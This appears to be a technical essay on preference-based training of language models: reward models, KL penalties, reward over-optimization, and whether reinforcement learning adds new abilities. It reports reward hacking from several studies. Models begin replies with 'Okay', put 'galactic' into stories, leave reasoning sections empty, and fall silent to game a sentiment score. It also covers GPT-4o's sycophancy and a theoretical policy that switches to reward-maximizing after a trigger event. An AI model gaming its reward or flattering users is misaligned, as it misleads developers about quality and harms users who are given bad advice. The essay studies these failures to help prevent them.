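Chat models learn from both a fixed log of people's judgments about pairs of answers and new answers that the model writes during training. People could not read all the new answers, so a network fitted to the log scores them. The training therefore depends on the old judgments being a good guide to answers written later.

### From comparisons to a reward

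Annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. Most rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then raises the chat model's average score, usually with a KL penalty.

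The reward model's score is an imperfect measure of quality because it only approximates the annotators' choices, which in turn only approximate what is good for users.

### A score that rises while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured the first gap by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a chat model against each proxy. Because the gold model was easy to run, they could use it to score the chat model's answers throughout the optimization.

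They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. This is reward over-optimization. For best-of-n, the change in the gold score fits

gold gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, so β here is not the penalty strength. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives these values.

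| KL from the original model | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |

The gain peaks where α − 2βd = 0, at d = 5, a divergence of 25 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). These numbers only illustrate the curve's shape. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

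Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and needs much more divergence to produce the same gains and damage. A divergence that is safe with one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small with another.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model may keep adding points for length after extra text has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy would be real, so the gold score would keep rising.

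More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. In their theory, the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparisons reveal nothing about an answer that appears in none of them. The best guess for such an answer is the average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%, and 300,000 comparisons can justify a divergence of about 13 nats at most.

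Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With their smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They selected and reweighted existing answers and did not train a chat model. The theory is too strict, because real reward models generalize to some unfamiliar answers, but it does explain why preference training has difficulty identifying good answers of a new kind.

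### A penalty that worked like stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning did not change the gold score at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score, so they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

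If the penalty works this way, it blocks both improvement and exploitation. With the numbers in the table, a run that stops at 9 nats misses 0.4 of the possible gain of 2.5, while a run that continues to 100 nats loses the whole gain. Developers can't find the best stopping point from the proxy score, because that score doesn't turn where the gain peaks.

New comparisons can shift the peak. They cover answers that the model has recently begun to write, so it can safely move further with them than with the old ones. In a simplified calculation by Gao and colleagues, the gold gain from reinforcement learning increases by β·d·log k if developers divide the distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each.

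The problem persists when developers train the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A change to the reward caused a well-known failure in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, which is called sycophancy. OpenAI also found that it validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

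In its review of the episode, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

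A KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing flattery, because flattery is already common in human writing and in chat models. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers. Raising that to 80% requires a divergence of only about 0.83 nats, less than the 1.06 needed to raise a better behavior from one in a million answers to 10%. The penalty can therefore allow the model to flatter in most answers while blocking a rare improvement.

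### A preference for familiar text

A reward model that predicted annotators perfectly might still discourage unusual answers, because annotators may prefer familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the correctness and overall helpfulness of answers separately.

The researchers paired answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They measured how probable each answer was under a base model, a language model that has had only its initial training on general text. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on probability was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

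Part of this effect may reflect real differences in quality. Clear, well-organized writing is easier to predict, and annotators may be right to find it more helpful than an equally correct but confusing answer.

*Verbalized Sampling* also works out what such a bias does during training. Write w for its weight, and suppose the learned reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + w·log π_ref(y)

Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

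π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Two equally good answers would keep their original relative probabilities without the bias, but the bias makes the more familiar one relatively more likely. This effect is larger when the KL penalty is weaker (smaller β). For example, if one joke starts out ten times as likely as another that is just as good, and w = 0.1, it becomes 100 times as likely at β = 0.1 and 1,000 times as likely at β = 0.05.

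The effect on a rare improvement can be worse. With an unbiased reward, halving β to 0.05 made the one-in-a-million answer in the earlier example nearly certain. If w is 0.1, that answer loses 0.1 × 13.8, or 1.38 points, for being rare, which is more than its true advantage of 1. Training then lowers its probability from one in a million to about one in 45 million at β = 0.1 and one in two billion at β = 0.05.

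These values of w are illustrative. One can't put 0.57 directly into the formula, because the HelpSteer estimates use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. But for any positive w, some answers are rare enough for the bias to cancel their advantage, and developers can't correct that by relaxing the anchor.

### Where the variety goes

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the imitation stage before preference training, and not only the annotators, may narrow a model's output. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions to write stories, then compared the variety of settings, genres, character names and other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones.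 In the researchers' own training runs, adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They conclude that the models were copying the narrow range of the fine-tuning data.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through each stage of training and measured how predictable each version's stories were to a base model from the other family. Imitation training made the stories about 9% less surprising per token in one family and 25% in the other, and preference training then slightly reversed the change. By this measure, most of the narrowing happened during imitation training. By another measure, though, the stories kept moving toward a style familiar to their own family's final model.

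*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) argues that imitation training need not reduce variety. It compares how often two answers to the same prompt match, for models and for the people they are meant to represent. On opinion surveys, answers from three of the four models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After enough fine-tuning on people's responses, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models were initially more varied than people and others less, and fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

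The two fine-tuning results are compatible. Imitation reproduces the variety in its training data, so fine-tuning on narrow examples makes a model's output less varied, while fine-tuning on data from a broad sample of people can make it more varied. Skobelev and colleagues do not extend this claim to preference training. They note that distortions built into the preference objective remain however much data developers collect, and they cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues in which a KL penalty alone did not preserve the reference model's diversity.

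An anchor can also protect variety if developers choose carefully what it holds fixed. Springer and colleagues train a model to write a short description of a text's topic and other features before the text itself. During fine-tuning, the model learns how to respond given the description, but not which descriptions to produce, so the range of subjects stays close to that of the initial training while the quality of the writing changes. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between standard fine-tuning and the base model.

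Much of the lost variety also seems to remain in the trained model. *Verbalized Sampling* recovers some of it by asking for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an automatic measure. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 when the model listed several jokes, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities, so the probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that the method does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

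A model can write more varied stories without writing a better one. But if training makes good, unusual answers rarer, later training has fewer chances to sample and reinforce them. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists DivPO as an example of methods that try to prevent this by treating rare, high-quality answers as preferred. These methods still need a trustworthy quality score, because they would also favor a rare answer that got a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

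### Models as judges of writing

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, which could strengthen the bias toward familiar text. If training made models both write predictably and rate predictable writing higher, each generation might make the next one's writing more predictable.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of such a shift in preference. They asked every version of their models to judge which of two stories by the other model family was better. Training did not raise any judge's probability of choosing the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so an increase of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. It also didn't measure how strongly human annotators favor familiar text.

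Training also made the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. When asked which story was "more creative," trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A reward based on that question could favor nonsense, even though the same judges passed the test when asked which story was better.

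### The safety case for limiting change

So far, anchoring to familiar behavior looks like a crude way to balance improvement against exploitation. The safety argument for it is that a strict limit can bound the harm even from exploits that nobody identified in advance.

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, offers the clearest guarantee of this kind. It ranks the reference policy's possible outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so if harm is never negative, expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

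With q = 0.01, a behavior with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most one in ten thousand. This limit applies to both a disastrous exploit and a brilliant improvement. Making q smaller would let the improvement become more common but would raise the limit on harm by the same factor.

A limit on KL divergence is looser because it restricts an average over outputs. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats. A policy with the same divergence could produce the one-in-a-million behavior 38% of the time.

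The quantilizer's guarantee holds only if the reference policy is already safe enough that 100 times its expected harm is acceptable. The limit must also apply to a complete plan. If a program quantilizes each of three successive decisions separately at q = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely as under the reference policy.

### When the anchor is only a model of people

Developers can't use real people as the reference policy during training, so they use a model that imitates them. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this substitution can remove much of the protection a reference policy provides.

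Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a good imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001. If a policy is identical to the imitator, the divergence from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite because the policy sometimes takes that action. Imitation training makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but safety depends on the divergence from the policy to the person.

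The main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof compares explanations that fit people's past behavior equally well.

Any program that has predicted people's actions correctly so far can be modified to behave the same way until some event that has never happened, and to maximize the reward from then on. The event might be the first conversation after a certain date. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so past data can't distinguish them. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the modified program keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight.

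When the event occurs, the imitator must still assign meaningful probability to the second program. A policy that switches to maximizing reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its entire remaining lifetime. The person whose behavior supplied the data might never act that way. More data helps only as simple events that have not yet happened run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that they run out extremely slowly.

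Their experiment shows part of the argument in a real model. They trained a copy of the language model Mixtral to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Another copy played the student, and the original served as the reference policy. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the reference policy to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often gave an empty reply too. The sentiment model scored each of the student's empty replies as neutral, which earned half a point. Most of the divergence came from starting the silence. Continuing it added little because the imitator assigns high probability to the continuation of a simple pattern. A judge model preferred conversations with the original teacher 85% of the time over those with the 10-nat version and 89% of the time over those with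 the 20-nat version.

A divergence of 10 nats can correspond to behavior that occurs once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The imitator gave this behavior more probability than people would, and reinforcement learning found it.

The theorem and the experiment both undermine the idea that a small divergence from a language model guarantees human-like behavior in unfamiliar situations. However, the theorem doesn't predict how current chat models will behave. No real imitator considers every program, and the theorem proves that a suitable policy exists without showing that training will find it. The experiment also didn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple.

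### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy. It keeps all the explanations of people's behavior that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the action gets zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program asks a person for help.

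As long as the correct explanation is among those kept, this policy never gives an action more probability than the person would. Limiting divergence from the policy therefore also limits divergence from the person. The program also asks less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite.

The method can't run exactly on any real computer, and nobody has yet found a good approximation for large models. It would also be very conservative, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit the potential of superhuman systems. At the parcel company, the program would ask a driver what to do instead of trying the trolley round, and a driver who has never thought of using a trolley won't suggest one.

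### Reward errors with heavy tails

The protection a KL penalty gives also depends on how large the reward's rare errors can be. Suppose an answer from the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of an error above t. A new policy could copy the reference in 99% of cases and, in the other 1%, choose only answers with errors above 10,000. Such answers have a total probability of one in a trillion under the reference, so the divergence is at most 0.01 × log(10¹²), or 0.28 nats. These errors still raise the average proxy reward by more than 100.

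This could not happen if the errors were normally distributed. In that case, by the argument Aouad and colleagues use for their limit, a divergence of K can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 0.74 for a divergence of 0.28.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). When reward errors have heavy tails, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement. When the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty produces real gains. The open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so the theorem identifies a risk developers should test for but does not show that it affects existing reward models.

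### Penalties aimed at exploits

A more selective method would restrict a model where the reward is unreliable and leave it free elsewhere. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to identify directly where the reward is reliable. They train the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token of the answers in its comparison data. They treat an answer as unsupported if it includes a token that this prediction rules out.

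The proxy reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where chance is 50%. The method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It reached a higher gold score than training with a KL penalty, and it kept improving at divergences where the penalized model was already getting worse.

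This shows that a KL penalty suppresses some real improvement, since a better-placed restriction allowed more of it. But the improvement came from within the region that the comparisons cover. Dai and colleagues remove an unnecessary limit inside that region and make the limit at its edge stricter. A truly new kind of answer gets the lowest value, as an action missing from the log does in pessimistic offline learning.

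*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that penalizes particular exploits as they appear. Every five training steps, a separate language model checks 32 recent answers for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and it can add one new penalty to a list. A judge model checks every answer against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Dynalize removes a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

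The researchers trained the same kind of model for 200 steps with and without the method and measured quality on separate benchmarks.

| Measure | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling quality, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling quality, final checkpoint | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Story quality, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Story quality, final checkpoint | 54.8 | 60.5 |
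| Reward model's score for stories, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Stopping the ordinary runs at their best point would have avoided the later decline but not matched Dynalize. The ordinary runs had therefore been exploiting the reward model instead of making improvements that the same model could support. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt.

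Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the exploits they had found in counseling and trained a new reward model. The chat model trained against the new reward model also exploited it, mostly in new ways.

Fixed lists of forbidden behavior have a similar weakness. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied the few names, such as Elara and Elias, that recur in stories by language models. When the researchers banned these names, the models began to overuse others and invented more unnatural ones. A method that kept a running count of names and chose among several suggestions lowered the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

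Dynalize can respond only after an exploit has appeared in several answers, and it relies on a language model to classify habits as undesirable. An unusual counseling technique that worked well could also spread through many replies and look like an exploit. The higher benchmark scores suggest that the method's benefits outweighed the harm from such mistakes, but language models graded those benchmarks too, so a good technique that the graders failed to recognize would not show up in the scores.

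## Reasoning models trained on answers that can be checked

The main argument for keeping a chat model close to familiar answers is that a reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. This argument is much weaker when a program can check the result. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 204, a checker gives 1 to any solution that ends in 204 and 0 to any other, however unusual the reasoning. Developers call this a verifiable reward. Lambert notes that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, and gives this as a reason the KL penalty now has a smaller role.

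Reasoning models are therefore a good place to look for improvements that the penalty had been suppressing. There is some evidence of such improvements, but training with verifiable rewards, with or without a penalty, has mostly made models reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

A checker also tests only part of what its designers care about. A correct number can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests without doing the task. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that earned its formatting reward while leaving its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model produced more empty sections.

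### Recipes without a reference policy

The first team to train language models on human preferences adjusted the penalty weight β automatically. According to Lambert, they chose a target divergence, then raised β by up to 2% per step when the model's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Later developers mostly fixed β at a small value, and many teams that train reasoning models now omit the penalty.

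*GLM-5* (2026), the report on one of the Chinese models mentioned earlier, says the developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement." Lambert reports that the recipes for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 have no reference policy.

These recipes still limit how far the model drifts from the policy that just wrote the answers. Developers usually generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities. GLM-5's training ignores a token when one probability is more than twice the other, and Kimi's recipe and TMax have similar rules. These rules don't keep the model near its original version, so small permitted changes can add up over hundreds of steps.

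In TMax, the terminal-agent recipe discussed earlier, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe other ways to prevent collapse. They computed the model's final layer at higher precision, made 32 attempts at each task instead of eight, and reduced faults in the machines that ran the tasks. Reducing those faults could allow training to run smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing after 300. With no penalty (β = 0), their nine-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal.

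The penalty may therefore have compensated for technical faults that the developers could fix directly. The source of the lost reward is less clear. Some of it may have come from shortcuts, since before the team repaired the tests, a language model judged those for 76% of the original tasks too weak to ensure a correct solution.

Other teams found that a penalty helped. In the visual-spatial experiments, training without one easily collapsed, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. Without a penalty, the model's choices quickly became uniform and its accuracy stopped rising. In another run, the researchers set β to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run had stalled, because the early penalty had kept the model's attempts varied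 enough for training to find further improvements.

Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy, as DeepSeek did. Each replacement loosens the limit. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) describes the ideal case, where the best policy of each round becomes the reference for the next. After many rounds, nearly all the probability lies on the answers with the highest reward, which keep their original proportions relative to one another. If three correct solutions begin at 6%, 3% and 1%, they end at about 60%, 30% and 10%.

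### Counting successes over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt can't show whether training gave a model a new solution or made an old one more frequent. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, the formula from the first section.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, so s = 0.0005. The chance of at least one success in 2,048 attempts is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁴⁸, or about 64%. If training raises s to 0.5, pass@1 goes from 0.05% to 50%, while pass@2,048 goes from 64% to almost 100%. Anyone who looked only at pass@1 would think the model had learned to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

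### One penalty, two opposite results

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, compared six penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a model with half a billion parameters. Their tasks have several correct solutions, and a program identifies which one the model has found. In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets. In MathIR, it solves algebra problems that allow different sequences of steps.

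They also tested an alternative called replay, which stores one example of each distinct correct solution found during training and continues to train on all of them equally. In the table, diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

| Training | PantryPlan pass@8 | PantryPlan diversity | MathIR pass@8 | MathIR diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
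| β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 | 0.816 | 0.039 |

The pass@8 figures without a penalty come from only two runs per task, but the contrast is large. In PantryPlan, the strong penalty preserved the original model's diversity of 0.91, and accuracy was higher than without a penalty. In MathIR, the same penalty cut accuracy by more than half.

The formula from the first section may explain why a single β can have such different effects. At β = 0.3, the penalty lets a correct answer become at most exp(1/0.3) ≈ 28 times as likely. A model that starts with a 10% success rate can reach 76%, but one that starts at 0.1% can reach only 2.7%. At that rate, it has about a 20% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

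MathIR is the clearest case in this section of a penalty that suppressed real improvement. A program had verified the solutions, and replay showed that the same small model could reach 0.816. However, MathIR's penalty coefficient of 0.3 is 300 times the one DeepSeek used, so the result doesn't show that the weak penalties in earlier reasoning models did similar harm.

### Do models gain abilities or reliability?

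In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the trained models did much better on one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models recovered many of the same solutions. On some tests the base models overtook the trained ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

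Several later experiments support this conclusion, at least for mathematics. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A short period of training mainly taught another model to present answers in the required format. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training improved the reasoning somewhat.

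Changing a small share of a model's tokens can produce a large gain in accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose single-attempt accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They let the untrained model write each answer but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

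The mixture also kept more of the original variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the accuracy gain therefore did not require the loss of variety that came with it.

ProRL (2025), the strongest early reply to Yue and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It argues that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills in fields where the base model has already had extensive training, but can add abilities elsewhere. ProRL used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model, so its success would show that a model can discover new solutions with such a penalty in place.

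In the October 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models and several others. They counted a question as solved if the model answered it correctly at least once. Most tests allowed between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question, though some allowed 16,384 and OLMo-2-1B was given 256.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
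| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

For every model in the comparison, the questions it could no longer solve outnumbered those it newly could. Most models also became much more accurate on a single attempt. On hard graph-coloring problems, where neighboring points must have different colors, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both ProRL and its base model solved every problem.

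Another task shows the opposite pattern at high k. On a set of counting puzzles, ProRL solved 28% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. After 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

ProRL was partly right about where new abilities appear. Of the 48 questions the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The first version also kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues show. But the second version also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so longer training on a wider range of tasks didn't produce a net expansion.

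### What thousands of attempts can prove

Some of these gains and losses are bound to be luck. Suppose two identical models each solve a question once in 2,000 attempts on average. With 2,048 attempts, each has a 64% chance of at least one success. In about 23% of such comparisons only the first model succeeds, and in another 23% only the second does. A table would list some questions as gained and others as lost even though training had changed nothing.

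ProRL-1.5B-v2's result is too lopsided to be chance. Of the 223 questions whose outcome changed, 175 were losses, more than eight standard deviations from the even split expected if gains and losses were equally likely. OLMo's 83 gains and 104 losses could easily be chance.

A model that stops solving a question in testing also hasn't necessarily lost the ability to solve it. If training lowers its success rate per attempt from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000, its chance of at least one success in 2,048 attempts falls from 64% to 19%. The model can still produce the solution, but usually won't within that many attempts.

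Lucky guesses are a more serious problem in mathematics. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 99.97% chance of being right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Real models do not guess so evenly, but a model whose answers vary widely still has an advantage when only one attempt has to be correct. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, ProRL's base model solved 28 within 8,192 attempts, and the first ProRL model solved 25. Wu and colleagues found that training can concentrate a model's final answers on fewer values, so some of the successes lost after training may have been lucky guesses.

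They also have evidence that guesses are not the whole explanation. They took solutions written by two stronger models to questions that only the base model had solved, and measured how probable ProRL and its base model each found the text. ProRL assigned these solutions a lower probability than its base model did in every comparison. It assigned a higher probability to solutions to questions that only ProRL had solved. This suggests that training changed access to the reasoning as well as to the answers. The evidence is indirect because the solutions came from other models rather than from the base model's own successes.

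Reading successful solutions would be a better way to detect lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked whether some of the base model's correct answers followed from valid reasoning, and Qu recommends reporting how many successes fail such a check. Lucky guesses are also less likely on tasks with many possible answers, such as writing a program or coloring a large graph.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. No finite test can show that a solution was completely absent before training. But a solution that appeared once in 2,000 attempts was practically unavailable to developers. A group of 16 training samples would include it less than 1% of the time. The earlier definition counts a better behavior that was very rare in the data as a novel improvement, so making it reliable is a real achievement even if the base model could have produced it by luck.

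### Tools, teachers and intermediate steps

An agent that uses tools can learn from each result before choosing its next action. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that this lets reinforcement learning take an agent beyond the base model's capabilities. Their questions required two searches, and in the hardest set the second search depended on what the first one found. To learn the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find who directed it.

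The base model and the agent trained with reinforcement learning each had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. On 100 questions that needed dependent searches, training raised the number solved from 77 to 81. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. Its lead widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiments the gap closed. The gain occurred even though training included a KL penalty toward the original model.

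Six changed questions are weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, five or more of the six would be gains about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger when combined with the 100 questions that needed two independent searches, where the agent also gained five and lost one. By chance, ten or more of the 12 changes would be gains about 2% of the time.

A limit of 64 attempts is also much lower than the limits Wu and colleagues used. If the base model solves a question once in 200 attempts on average, it has only a 27% chance of solving it within 64. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis suggests that training mostly shifted the agent toward strategies it already had and improved how it used the information it found. Their results show that tool-using agents outperformed the base model at 64 attempts, but don't rule out that the base model would catch up with more.

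The same experiment included an agent that imitated expert solutions to the same 200 training questions. It solved 73 of the dependent-search questions, fewer than the base model. The agent that had learned from its own attempts solved nine questions that the imitating agent did not, and missed one that the imitating agent solved.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger expansion. They began with a problem in the usual training method. For each question, it samples a group of answers and compares every reward with the group's average:

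advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every answer to a problem fails, each reward equals the average of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This rules out learning from problems just beyond the model's ability. About 40% of the tasks that TMax sampled produced 32 failures out of 32.

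Cai and colleagues first used 256 attempts per problem to find the problems the model almost never solved. In each of three rounds, a teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. The model briefly trained to imitate them, then went back to reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

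The curriculum supplied solutions that the model's own sampling had failed to find. At most 60 written solutions helped with problems in separate tests, so the models didn't simply memorize them. But the solutions came from the teacher. The result shows how to extend a student's abilities toward a teacher's, and it leaves open how a model could find a solution that no teacher has.

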